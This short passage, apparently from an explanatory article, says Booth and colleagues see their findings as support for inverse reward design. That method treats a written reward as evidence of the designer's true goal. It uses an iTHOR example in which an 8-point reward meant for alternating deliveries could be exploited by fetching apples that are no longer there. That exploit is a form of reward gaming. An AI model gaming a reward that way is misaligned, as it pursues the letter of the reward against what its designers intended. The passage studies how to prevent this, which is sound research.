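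Booth and colleagues also see their results as support for *inverse reward design*, which tries to infer the designer's true goal by treating the written reward as evidence of it. With the iTHOR function, such a method could allow for the possibility that the designer meant the 8 points to reward alternating deliveries, not setting out to fetch apples that are no longer there.
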